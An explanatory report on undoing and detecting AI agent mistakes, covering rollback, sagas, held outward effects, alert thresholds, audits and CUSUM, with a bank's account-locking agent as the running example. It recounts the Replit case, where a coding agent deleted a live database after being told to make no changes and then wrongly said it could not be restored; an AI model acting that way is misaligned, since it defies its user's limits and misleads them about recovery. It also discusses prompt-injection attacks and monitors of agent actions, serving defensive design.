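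The evidence that the ratings are correct is weak. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Their program passed all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the program's own rules. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were more severe. Of the 31 tools in the sample originally rated R1, the class that lets an agent change something and notify people afterwards, Sufi gave two that rating.

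They also applied the classes to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs and compared them with a simpler rule, which was to ask before every action that changes something. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their system would have asked about that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks. The classes did not reduce interruptions: in 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

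### Undo and damage confinement in GoEx

Post-facto validation, as Patil and colleagues proposed it in 2024, relies on undo and damage confinement. Their GoEx software can undo an action in two ways. Versioning keeps the earlier state, or holds a database transaction open until the user confirms it. This restores the old data reliably, but other users may have to wait. Reversal runs a second command that cancels the first. Other users can keep working, but a language model may have written the second command, and it may be wrong.

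GoEx can test a proposed reversal on a small copy of the database first. For requests to outside services, it records whether each reversal worked, so that a faulty reversal should fail only once. Even one failure is unacceptable, however, if the agent has deleted the only copy of something.

GoEx limits the damage from actions that cannot be undone by giving the agent access only to the service named in the user's request. An agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, would not have access to the user's bank account. It could still post the company's salary list to everyone on Slack, because the restriction does not cover what the agent does within a service.

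Patil and colleagues described a design but reported no measurements of how well it recovers. This was normal for the field. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works and no measurement of recovery in any of them. A few research groups have since measured parts of the recovery process.

### Restoring a snapshot

The simplest way to undo an action is to save a copy of the files before the agent acts and restore it if the action proves wrong. This works well when nobody else has changed the files in the meantime, which becomes less likely the longer the alert takes.

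Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a different paragraph after the agent's mistake. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A guard that restored only files unchanged since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work in all four files. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

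The usual undo can even remove the wrong change. Programmers use Git to keep a history of their code, and a common Git command removes the latest saved change from that history. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

Restoring a snapshot also can't take back anything that has left the system, such as a sent message. *ACRFence* (2026) relates this to the "output commit problem", long familiar in computing. Agents make the problem worse because the model may word the same request differently after a restore, and software that looks for exact duplicates may then let a second payment through.

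The restored agent may also repeat its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. They used a language model to make these judgements, so the counts are rough.

### Running the actions backwards

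Instead of copying everything, software can log each action together with whatever is needed to reverse it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built such a log for agents that repair cloud computing services:

1. Before each change, the software records the command and the earlier state of whatever it affects.
2. It refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
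3. After at most 20 commands, it computes a severity score from active alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
4. If the score is worse than at the start, it reverses the commands, last one first.

Chen and colleagues prove that a repair never ends with a higher score than it started with, provided that every reversal is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. The system can still get worse during the repair. In one of their examples, a successful upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and customers would feel the effects of the increase. Harm that the score doesn't measure, such as a lost record, would not trigger a reversal. STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, but those results measure how well it repairs faults more than how exactly it undoes its own changes.

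A log of this kind gives people a recovery plan only after the agent has acted. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps to undo an action first, so a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action.

### Compensation in a saga

Some tasks involve several organisations, and no single log can reverse every step. In 1987, database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long transactions. A saga divides the task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order.

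*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a holiday and emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the car and the hotel, but the hotel keeps a cancellation fee and the email has already been sent.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one of the bank's agents charges a wrong fee and another credits the customer for it. If the first agent then compensates by refunding the fee, the customer is repaid twice.

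An agent also needs to know which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied lost acknowledgements, where a remote service carries out a request but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again and may charge a customer's card twice. Agents completed 84% of the tasks when the connection held, but recovered in only 47% of those same tasks when the reply was lost.

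When agents simply retried, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. It eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose services supported it. In five others with no protection against repeats, every retry test produced a duplicate. The main study used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in commercial models.

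### Holding outward effects in a queue

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives two options for an effect that a system can record but not restore, such as a payment: compensate for it or withhold it. To withhold an email, software puts it in a queue and tells the agent so, and the agent continues its task. When the agent finishes, the software checks the task and either releases or discards the email.

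Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on tasks that should not have sent their email, such as when a step had failed or information had gone out of date. They ran 500 such tasks with each method and counted the emails sent anyway.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Holding the email until the task is settled | 0 |
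| The same, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much the queue depends on the classification, since software doesn't hold an email classified as reversible.

Holding back effects helped much less with ordinary failures. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without duplicates or leftovers. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16, and none of the six other methods completed more than two.

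A queue also lets software check a whole task at once. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a queue with a private copy of the agent's files. It examines every change and message the agent proposes, then applies all of them or none. This lets it detect when a harmless-looking command would delete an unusually large number of files. In testing, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The team designed both the tasks and the rules, so Cordon would probably catch fewer problems elsewhere. Discarding the changes took about four milliseconds, but Cordon can't take back a message it has already released.

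If a task ends with two held emails and the second fails after the first has gone out, no queue can prevent the task from being left half done. Holding also doesn't work for actions that have to happen immediately.

### When a veto window helps

A queue with a fixed delay gives people time to veto an action before it runs. This works only if someone can notice a problem and object within the delay, and if the action can wait that long.

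The account lock fails on both counts. After the faulty app update, the agent ran for 50 minutes before the analyst suspended it. With a two-minute window, the first locks would have taken effect long before anyone knew of the problem. A 50-minute window would have stopped every wrong lock, but it would also have given real thieves 50 minutes to empty accounts. A letter closing an account can wait a day, which is long enough for a person to read it. Even a long window doesn't help people who never learn of it, as happened with many of Michigan's fraud notices.

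### What unlocking an account leaves behind

An analyst can unlock a wrongly locked account in seconds. If the bank refused no payments in the meantime, the customer may never know. But if the lock blocked a rent payment due that afternoon, unlocking the account doesn't undo the missed payment. The bank can then only compensate the customer, which isn't enough if the customer loses the flat.

The same action can therefore move through several of the four groups over time. The bank estimates that monitoring averts 70% of the harm. This figure is an average across customers who lost nothing and customers who lost a great deal, and it falls when the response is slower.

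The bank should also log every payment refused because of a lock, so that staff know which payments to resend as well as which accounts to unlock. Better still, the agent could let regular payments to familiar payees through while it blocks everything else. The rent would then arrive even if the agent was wrong, and a thief would find it hard to profit from the exception.

### A faulty update withdrawn after 78 minutes

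CrowdStrike frequently updates the security software on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update caused a memory error that crashed Windows, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

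Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had already crashed had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file. Some kept crashing before they could, and a company statement reposted as *revised statement on falcon content* (2024) gave their owners a workaround.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to full recovery. But both figures include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use on 24 July was probably lower than 97%.

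CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but its customers spent days dealing with the consequences. A staged release would have helped more than a faster withdrawal. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed in those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file in half the time would have spared at most the computers that received it in the last 39 minutes.

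### A deleted database that could be restored

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes.

Lemkin described the episode in public posts at the time. The agent told him that Replit's rollback feature could not recover the data, but when he later tried the feature, it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company kept backups which users could restore with one click. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from those holding live data.

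The dispute over whether anyone could restore the database was about whose word to trust. The agent said a restore was impossible, but it was guessing, and it had just made a serious mistake. A user who believed it might have abandoned the data or started rebuilding it by hand. An equally confident guess that a deletion was reversible would have been more dangerous. The only good evidence that data can be restored is a restore that somebody has tried, ideally before an emergency and by the people who would have to do it.

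### How much to leave unreviewed

An agent that has gone wrong can keep doing harm until someone contains it. Designers can therefore limit unreviewed actions by the harm that could build up in that time. In the worst case, every action in the period is wrong, and the harm is:

actions per minute × minutes until containment × harm per wrong action that repair cannot prevent

In the bank's example, the agent wrongly locked six accounts a minute for 50 minutes, and each wrong lock left $60 of harm after repair, for a total of $18,000. If the bank were willing to lose at most $3,000 in one such episode, it could allow 50 locks in 50 minutes, or one a minute, and send any beyond that to an analyst. If it could contain the agent in 25 minutes, it could allow two a minute.

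The agent normally locks 15 accounts an hour, so a limit of 60 would rarely matter. But in a real attack that called for 400 locks an hour, the other 340 would each wait ten minutes for approval. Each delay would add about $30 in expected theft, or roughly $10,000 an hour in total, even if enough analysts were available. In a false surge like the one after the app update, the limit would save up to $15,000. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how often the bank expects each kind of surge.

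Limiting speed does not reduce the harm from a single large action. Wrongly deleting old customer records does $100,000 of harm, and monitoring prevents only a tenth of it, so one command could cost $90,000. To keep the loss within $3,000, the bank would have to split the deletion into at least 30 batches and check the effects of each before starting the next. If each check took a day, storing the remaining records would cost about $73, while having a person approve the whole deletion beforehand costs $36.

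## How to set the threshold for an alert

Slowing an agent down limits the damage only if somebody learns that its actions are wrong. At the bank, this depends on the anomaly detector, which scores each account lock and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. For example, the score might rise if the customer has just changed phones, because a new phone often explains why the agent mistook the owner for a thief.

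A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how rare wrong locks are and how much harm a miss or a false alarm does.

### Reading an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off that a detector offers. The horizontal axis gives the false alarm rate, the share of good actions that the detector flags. The vertical axis gives the detection rate, the share of bad actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold moves the detector along the curve from the bottom left corner, where nothing triggers an alert and both rates are zero, to the top right corner, where everything triggers an alert and both rates are 100%.

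The curve for a detector that flags actions at random is the straight diagonal between the corners. A useful detector's curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest-scoring actions are mostly bad, and flattens out later, when the remaining bad actions look much like good ones. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the curve should never dip below the straight line between any two of its points. An operator could get any result on that line by switching at random between the two thresholds, so a setting below it is not worth using.

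Tests of auto mode's classifier give two such points. The fast filter alone detected 93.4% of overreaching actions with a false alarm rate of 8.5%. With the reasoning stage added, the classifier detected 83% with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Using the filter alone therefore raises detection by about ten percentage points and false alarms by about eight. This tradeoff may be worse than it looks, because there may be a thousand good actions for every bad one, which the curve doesn't show.

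### When a look is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of having a person look at one action, H the harm a bad action does if nobody steps in, and a the share of that harm that the person could still avert. A look at a bad action saves a × H and a look at a good action saves nothing, while both cost c. An alert is therefore worth sending when

probability that the action is bad × a × H > c

Dividing both sides by a × H gives the threshold:

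probability that the action is bad > c ÷ (a × H)

Weather forecasters have long used the same rule. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes it as taking precautions when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, they are worth taking when the chance of a storm is above 10%.

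Suppose an analyst spends five minutes investigating each alert, at a cost of $5, and a wrong account lock causes $200 of harm, spread evenly over the first 100 minutes. An analyst who gets to the lock after 20 minutes can still prevent 80% of the harm. The table applies the rule to this mistake and three others, again with invented figures.

| Mistake | H | a | Saved by a look | Alert when the probability exceeds |
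|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to an internal note | $4 | 1 | $4 | Never |
| Wrong account lock | $200 | 0.8 | $160 | 3.1% |
| Wrong deletion of old records | $100,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| Statement emailed to the wrong customer, who has read it | $500 | 0 | $0 | Never |

A 1 in 2,000 chance that a deletion is wrong is enough to justify a review, even though the bank can recover only a tenth of the harm. Reviewing the internal note is never worthwhile, however likely it is to be wrong, because the review costs more than the mistake. If the bank used the same probability threshold for every kind of action, it would either send its analysts too many alerts about trivial errors or miss the expensive ones.

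The costs in the rule need to be measured from the same baseline. If the bank counts the $160 saved by a true alert as a gain and also counts the $160 lost to a miss as a cost, it counts the same money twice and sets the threshold at half what it should be. To avoid this double counting, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from the position before the decision.

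The rule also needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one, even if it runs from 0 to 1. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers ranks cases well but gives estimates that are too close to 0 or 1. He advises finding the cut-off for such a classifier by experiment. Training can also distort the score, because developers often train a detector on equal numbers of good and bad examples when bad ones are scarce in real records. If such a detector rates a lock 90% likely to be wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 1% of real locks are wrong, Elkan's correction multiplies those odds by 1/99, lowering the probability to about 8%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the probability falls below 1%, and the lock no longer merits an alert. The correction assumes that wrong locks look the same as they did in training and are only rarer.

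The cost rule minimises the average loss, which may not be what an organisation cares about most. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes on average one day in 30, where guarding against it costs a tenth of the damage it would do. A false alarm rate of 8% minimised the average monthly loss, but minimising the loss in an unusually bad month required a rate of 23%. On the ROC curve he assumed, moving to the higher rate raises the share of hazards detected from a little under half to about three-quarters. Stephenson treats the events as independent, and he expects that bad months would matter more if hazards arrived in clusters. If one very bad month could bankrupt a firm, the firm therefore has a reason to set its thresholds lower than the cost rule suggests.

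### Harm that is already complete

An alarming mistake doesn't always justify a page. If the agent has emailed a customer's statement to a stranger who has already read it, nobody can undo the disclosure, so a is zero. A page at three in the morning would wake an analyst for no benefit. The bank should instead log the event for someone to read on the next working day, when staff can apologise to the customer and look for the cause.

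The same mistake is worth a page if the agent is likely to repeat it. A corrupted address list might send the next thousand statements to the wrong addresses, and an analyst who suspends the agent can prevent those errors, though not the first. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its faulty update likewise prevented further harm. *H* should therefore include all the harm the agent would do before someone noticed without an alert, and *a* should be the share of that total that a prompt response could prevent.

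For the account lock, the share of the harm that an analyst can still avert, a, falls as time passes. After 90 minutes the analyst can avert only a tenth of the harm, or $20, so the lock must be at least 25% likely to be wrong to justify five minutes of the analyst's time. After 100 minutes the lock should be recorded without an alert, although an analyst who finds that it was wrong should still unlock the account.

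### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Suppose the bank's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. Its detector has the same error rates as auto mode's full classifier, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate. On an average day, the detector flags 8.3 of the 10 bad actions. It also flags 0.4% of the 9,990 good ones, or about 40 false alarms. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day and still gets 10 wrong, the number of true alerts stays the same but false alarms rise to about 400.

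| | 10 bad actions in 10,000 | 10 bad actions in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 40 | 400 |
| Precision | 17% | 2% |
| False alarm rate at which half the alerts would be real | 0.083% | 0.0083% |

The last row gives the false alarm rate at which false alarms equal true alerts in number. It is the number of true alerts divided by the number of good actions. For 10,000 actions this is 8.3 ÷ 9,990, or one false alarm in about 1,200 good actions. For 100,000 it is one in about 12,000, which would require a detector with 48 times fewer false alarms than the one assumed. Catching more of the bad actions hardly helps. A detector that missed none would reach a precision of 20% for 10,000 actions and 2.4% for 100,000.

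Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, which uses software to spot break-ins from a computer system's logs. He imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. He grouped the records in tens, giving 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If one in 100,000 harmless events set off a false alarm, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real for a detector that caught every intrusion, and 58% for one that caught 70% of them. If one in 1,000 did, even a detector that caught every intrusion would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions.

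Axelsson then compared published test results with this requirement. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best of those that looked for known signs of an attack came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that the tests resembled real use. The results are old, and Axelsson said his base rate was an assumption, but the arithmetic still applies. He expected the problem to grow because faster computers log more activity without attracting proportionally more intruders.

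An alert with low precision can still save more than it costs. Suppose each bad action is a wrong lock, and reviewing one saves $160. In the first case, the 48 daily alerts cost $241 in analysts' time and save about $1,330. In the second case, the 408 alerts save the same amount but cost about $2,040, so the bank would do better to send none. Palmer and Richardson measure the value of a forecast on a scale where 0 is the best policy that uses only the base rate and 1 is perfect foresight. The detector scores about 0.7 in the first case and about −0.5 in the second.

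A threshold can also be too low even when the average alert is worth checking, because the alerts just above the threshold are the least likely to be real. In the first case, switching from the full classifier to the fast filter alone would add about 810 alerts a day, of which only one would be real. Stephenson expresses the limit as a slope on the ROC curve, meaning the extra detection gained per extra false alarm. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until that gain no longer justifies the effort of checking the extra alerts. The rarer the bad actions are, the steeper the curve has to be at that point.

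### When analysts can handle only 120 alerts a day

The calculation so far assumes that the bank can review as many alerts as it wants at $5 each. In practice, it has a fixed number of analysts on any given day. If they can review 120 alerts, which takes ten hours at five minutes each, and the detector sends 408, choosing 120 at random would catch about 2.4 of the 8.3 bad actions. Raising the threshold so that only the 120 highest-scoring actions trigger an alert should catch more, because the score contains some information about which actions are bad. The false alarm rate would then have to be a little over 0.1%.

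When analysts have no spare time, each five-minute review of an alert displaces a review of another. Suppose the first alert they don't have time for has a 4% chance of being real. Reviewing it would save $6.40 on average and cost $5 in wages, so the bank should pay for more analyst time. If that alert had only a 1% chance of being real, reviewing it would save $1.60 on average, and the analysts should review fewer than the 120 alerts they have time for. The threshold depends on whichever limit is stricter, the analysts' time or the point at which a review costs more than it saves.

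A threshold chosen for an ordinary day will fail when the agent makes many mistakes at once. When the app update made the agent misread hundreds of customers, wrong locks would have filled the queue within minutes. A detector that always showed the top 120 would have hidden most of them, and analysts who reviewed the oldest alerts first would have spent their time on harm they could no longer prevent. The bank can guard against both problems by ranking alerts by how much harm an analyst can still prevent, and by paging someone when far more actions exceed the usual threshold than analysts can review that day.

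### Getting more from the same analysts

The bank can try to improve the detector, send alerts only on consequential actions, rank the alerts, or deliver them in groups. The first two change the precision. The table starts from the case with 10 bad actions in 100,000.

| Change | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
| Half as many misses | 9.2 | 400 | 2.2% |
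| A tenth as many false alarms | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| Alerts only on the 5,000 most consequential actions | 6.6 | 20 | 25% |

A better detector is the most attractive option and the hardest to get. When the bank adjusts the threshold, it can reduce missed cases only by raising more false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing one without increasing the other usually takes new evidence, such as whether the locked-out customer has phoned and passed an identity check. A detector that lacks the evidence it needs raises false alarms. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that saw the agent's commands but not the user's requests. It missed the fewest bad actions of any version, but Anthropic rejected it because it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

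Restricting alerts to consequential actions needs no new technology. The last row assumes that 8 of the 10 bad actions are among the 5,000 consequential ones, which raises the base rate in that group to 16 in 10,000. The bank no longer catches two minor mistakes, but it cuts its analysts' work by more than 90%. The saving depends on a good list of consequential actions, since some, like Michigan's questionnaires, look routine and could be left off.

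Ranking actions avoids a sharp line between consequential and trivial ones. The detector multiplies each action's probability of being bad by a × H and sorts the actions by the result, largest first. Checking a deletion with a 2% chance of being wrong is worth $200, so it comes before a lock with a 50% chance, which is worth $80 to check. Analysts work down the list until they run out of time or the next check is worth less than $5. This makes good use of limited time, but analysts don't reach any type of mistake that the detector consistently underrates, because it stays at the bottom of the list.

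Another way to handle a low base rate is to wait after the first signal before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that specify how long to wait. It observes that a user may still be more likely innocent than not after a signal, so acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable while a suspected intruder is still looking around, because a second signal may settle whether the suspicion is right, but it is a poor fit for a wrong lock, which costs the customer $2 for every minute of delay.

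### Interrupting now or waiting

Without an alert, an analyst will often still look later, when they next open the queue, but the cost rule compares looking now with never looking. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) works out when a computer should interrupt someone who would eventually get to a message anyway. Its main example is email, but the reasoning applies to any alert.

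The cost of interruption depends on what the person is doing. Software can't observe this directly, so it uses the calendar, the sound in the room, and keyboard and mouse activity to estimate the probability of each state, such as being in a meeting, writing or browsing. It then averages the cost of interruption over those states, weighted by probability. The cost of delayed review is the rate at which the message loses value, multiplied by the time until the person would read it without an alert. The computer should interrupt when the cost of delayed review is higher than the cost of interruption.

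Suppose a lock has a 25% chance of being wrong, and a wrong lock does $2 of harm a minute. The expected loss is 50 cents a minute, so if the analyst will next open the queue in 40 minutes, waiting costs $20. The five-minute review costs $5 whether it happens now or later, so it doesn't affect the decision. Interrupting routine paperwork might cost an extra $3, so the bank should interrupt. Interrupting a call with a customer whose account a thief is emptying might cost $30, so the alert should wait. If the analyst were going to open the queue in five minutes, waiting would cost only $2.50, so the alert should wait even if the analyst is doing paperwork.

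Horvitz and colleagues extend the calculation to groups of messages. The value of a combined alert is the sum of what each message is worth to the reader, minus the cost of one interruption, which grows with the amount of information in the alert. At night, when nobody will open the queue until morning, a page that an analyst answers within 20 minutes saves an average of $40 for each such lock. If waking the analyst costs $100, one lock can wait, but ten together justify a page. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values overstates the benefit when several messages concern the same thing, such as ten alerts about a single loss on one customer's account.

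They built a program called Priorities to estimate how urgent each email was, using clues such as the sender, the number of recipients and phrases like "right away". One of them scored 200 of his own messages by hand, and the program's estimates correlated with his scores at 0.9. The result is promising, but it comes from a single reader who had helped to design the program, and it is little evidence of how well software can judge whether a person is free. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of later research, reports that the same interruption at work bothers some people and not others, which suggests that the bank would have to estimate separately how much an interruption bothers each analyst.

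False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next alert. Roulston and Smith account for this in *The boy who cried wolf* by adding a compliance rate to the weather forecaster's rule. This rate is the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it.

### Estimating what the detector missed

These calculations can use the detector's real miss rate only if somebody measures it, and the alerts alone aren't enough because missed errors raise no alert. The simplest method is a random audit, in which the bank samples locks that raised no alert and an analyst checks whether each was correct, for instance by phoning the customer.

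If an analyst checks 300 unflagged locks and finds nothing wrong, the rate of wrong locks may still be above zero. When n random checks are all clean, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 checks. If the rate were exactly 3/n, the chance of n clean checks in a row would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. Doctors call this bound the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn it, so that they don't take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

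If 300 unflagged locks are checked and none is wrong, the upper limit on the share of unflagged locks that are wrong is 1%. The bank's monthly table has 9,415 unflagged locks, and 1% of those is 94. The detector caught 90 wrong locks that month, so it could have missed more than half of the total even if the audit was clean. It actually missed only 10, and an audit of 300 would find none of them about 72% of the time. To show that the miss rate was below 20%, the bank would need about 1,250 clean checks, which would cost about $6,250 at $5 each, and a sample that large would probably include at least one of the 10.

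The limit also assumes that the analyst recognises every wrong lock they check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients it covered and for how long. If the analyst recognises only 60% of wrong locks, 300 checks are equivalent to 180 perfect ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

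An upper limit is a poor estimate to use in the cost rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that when drug companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to a side effect that no trial participant had, they can make it look more common than it is. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that such caution can lead to worse decisions later, and that it is better to estimate the rate candidly, using everything already known about it. A statistician starting with no information could estimate either 16 or 31 misses from the bank's clean audit, depending on which of two standard ways of expressing ignorance they chose. Audits from earlier months would be a better starting point than either.

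The bank can find more misses with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged locks have scores close to the threshold and contain 8 of the 10 misses. An analyst who checks 200 of these and 100 of the remaining 8,415 will find 1.6 misses on average, compared with 0.3 in a purely random sample of 300. To estimate the total number of misses, the analyst counts each miss from the first group as 5 and each miss from the second as 84, because each lock checked represents about that many locks in its group.

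A weighted sample is only as good as the score used to weight it. If a whole class of wrong locks gets a low score, the 100 checks in the second group could easily include none of them, and the upper limit on wrong locks in that group would still be 3%, or about 250 locks. A weighted sample is good for collecting examples to improve the detector, but a random sample is better for discovering kinds of wrong locks that the detector misses. A bank with time for 300 checks could reasonably split them between the two.

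### A trial run before launch

Before launch, the bank can run the detector on live actions and store the scores without sending alerts. After a few weeks, it can count how many alerts each threshold would have produced on quiet and busy days, then pick a threshold that produces no more alerts than its analysts can handle. The scores alone do not show which alerts would have identified real problems.

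To learn that, the bank can run the agent in the same period with approval required for every lock, and have analysts investigate each proposal properly. A month of 10,000 proposals would include about 100 wrong ones. If the detector missed 10 of those, its miss rate would probably lie between about 5% and 18%. If only 10 in 100,000 actions were bad, the bank would need to investigate a million to find 100 bad ones, so it would have to plant known mistakes among the real actions and count how many the detector flags. This method only measures how well the detector finds the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant.

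Axelsson described how this can mislead. In a large test sponsored by the US military's research agency, detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to their designers. Their false alarm rates did not rise, but he suspected that this was because the harmless traffic in the final test closely resembled the training data. A detector that had learned that traffic too narrowly could do well in the test and still raise false alarms in real use, when it met harmless but unfamiliar behaviour. The bank's trial has the same gap if no app update happens during it. The bank should recheck the threshold after every change to the app or the agent, since either can suddenly alter both the base rate and the scores.

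## How to detect failures spread over many actions

A detector that scores account locks one at a time can miss a failure that shows only across many of them. The bank's agent may gradually make more mistakes, each of which looks like the occasional error the bank already tolerates. An agent may take a series of individually harmless steps that together do something forbidden. Or one fault, such as a bad app update, may affect hundreds of customers at once while the bank treats each complaint as a separate case. To catch these failures, the bank has to add up evidence across actions and decide how much justifies an alert.

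### A running score for a slow rise in errors

Suppose 1% of locks normally block a rightful owner, and the bank wants to know if that share rises to 3%. An alert sent whenever three of the last 100 locks were wrong would produce false alarms, because even at the normal rate, about 8% of batches of 100 contain three or more wrong locks by chance.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score instead:

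new score = max(0, old score + points for the latest action)

Each wrong lock adds points to a score, and each correct lock subtracts them. The score never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a limit. Without the floor at zero, a long run of correct locks would push the score far down, and later errors would have to make up the difference before they could trigger the alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) gives this delay as the reason for resetting negative scores to zero.

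The points come from comparing the two error rates. A wrong lock is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, and a correct lock is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.099 and −0.0204. The first is about 54 times the size of the second, so the bank can add 54 points for each wrong lock and subtract one for each correct lock. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces this yes-or-no version of the test to Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999).

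At the normal rate of 1%, the points average 0.01 × 54 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.45 per lock, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 3%, they average +0.65 per lock, so the score climbs. The table shows the average number of locks before an alarm when the score starts at zero. Times are based on 15 locks an hour.

| Limit | Locks before a false alarm, at 1% | Locks before a true alarm, at 3% |
|---|---|---|
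| 100 | 780 (2 days) | 113 (8 hours) |
| 200 | 8,500 (24 days) | 264 (18 hours) |
| 300 | 68,000 (6 months) | 417 (28 hours) |

Raising the limit by 100 points delays detection by about 150 locks but makes false alarms at least eight times rarer. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The result for the delay is classical, and *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also derives it for its own version of the test.

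Suppose an analyst takes two hours to investigate each false alarm, at a cost of $120. Raising the limit from 200 to 300 saves about seven false alarms in six months, or $840. But each time the error rate really rises, the higher limit also lets through about three extra wrong locks, which together cost about $180. The higher limit is cheaper unless the error rate rises five or more separate times in six months.

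The same score also reacts to sudden faults. Four wrong locks in a row add 216 points, enough to pass a limit of 200.

To run the test, the bank has to know which locks were wrong, and it often learns this late. If it counts a lock as correct once a day has passed without the customer phoning and proving their identity, every alarm for a slow rise comes a day later than shown in the table. If only half of the wrongly locked customers phone, a rise from 1% to 3% appears to the bank as a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, which takes about twice as many locks to detect.

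### How fast the error allowance is running out

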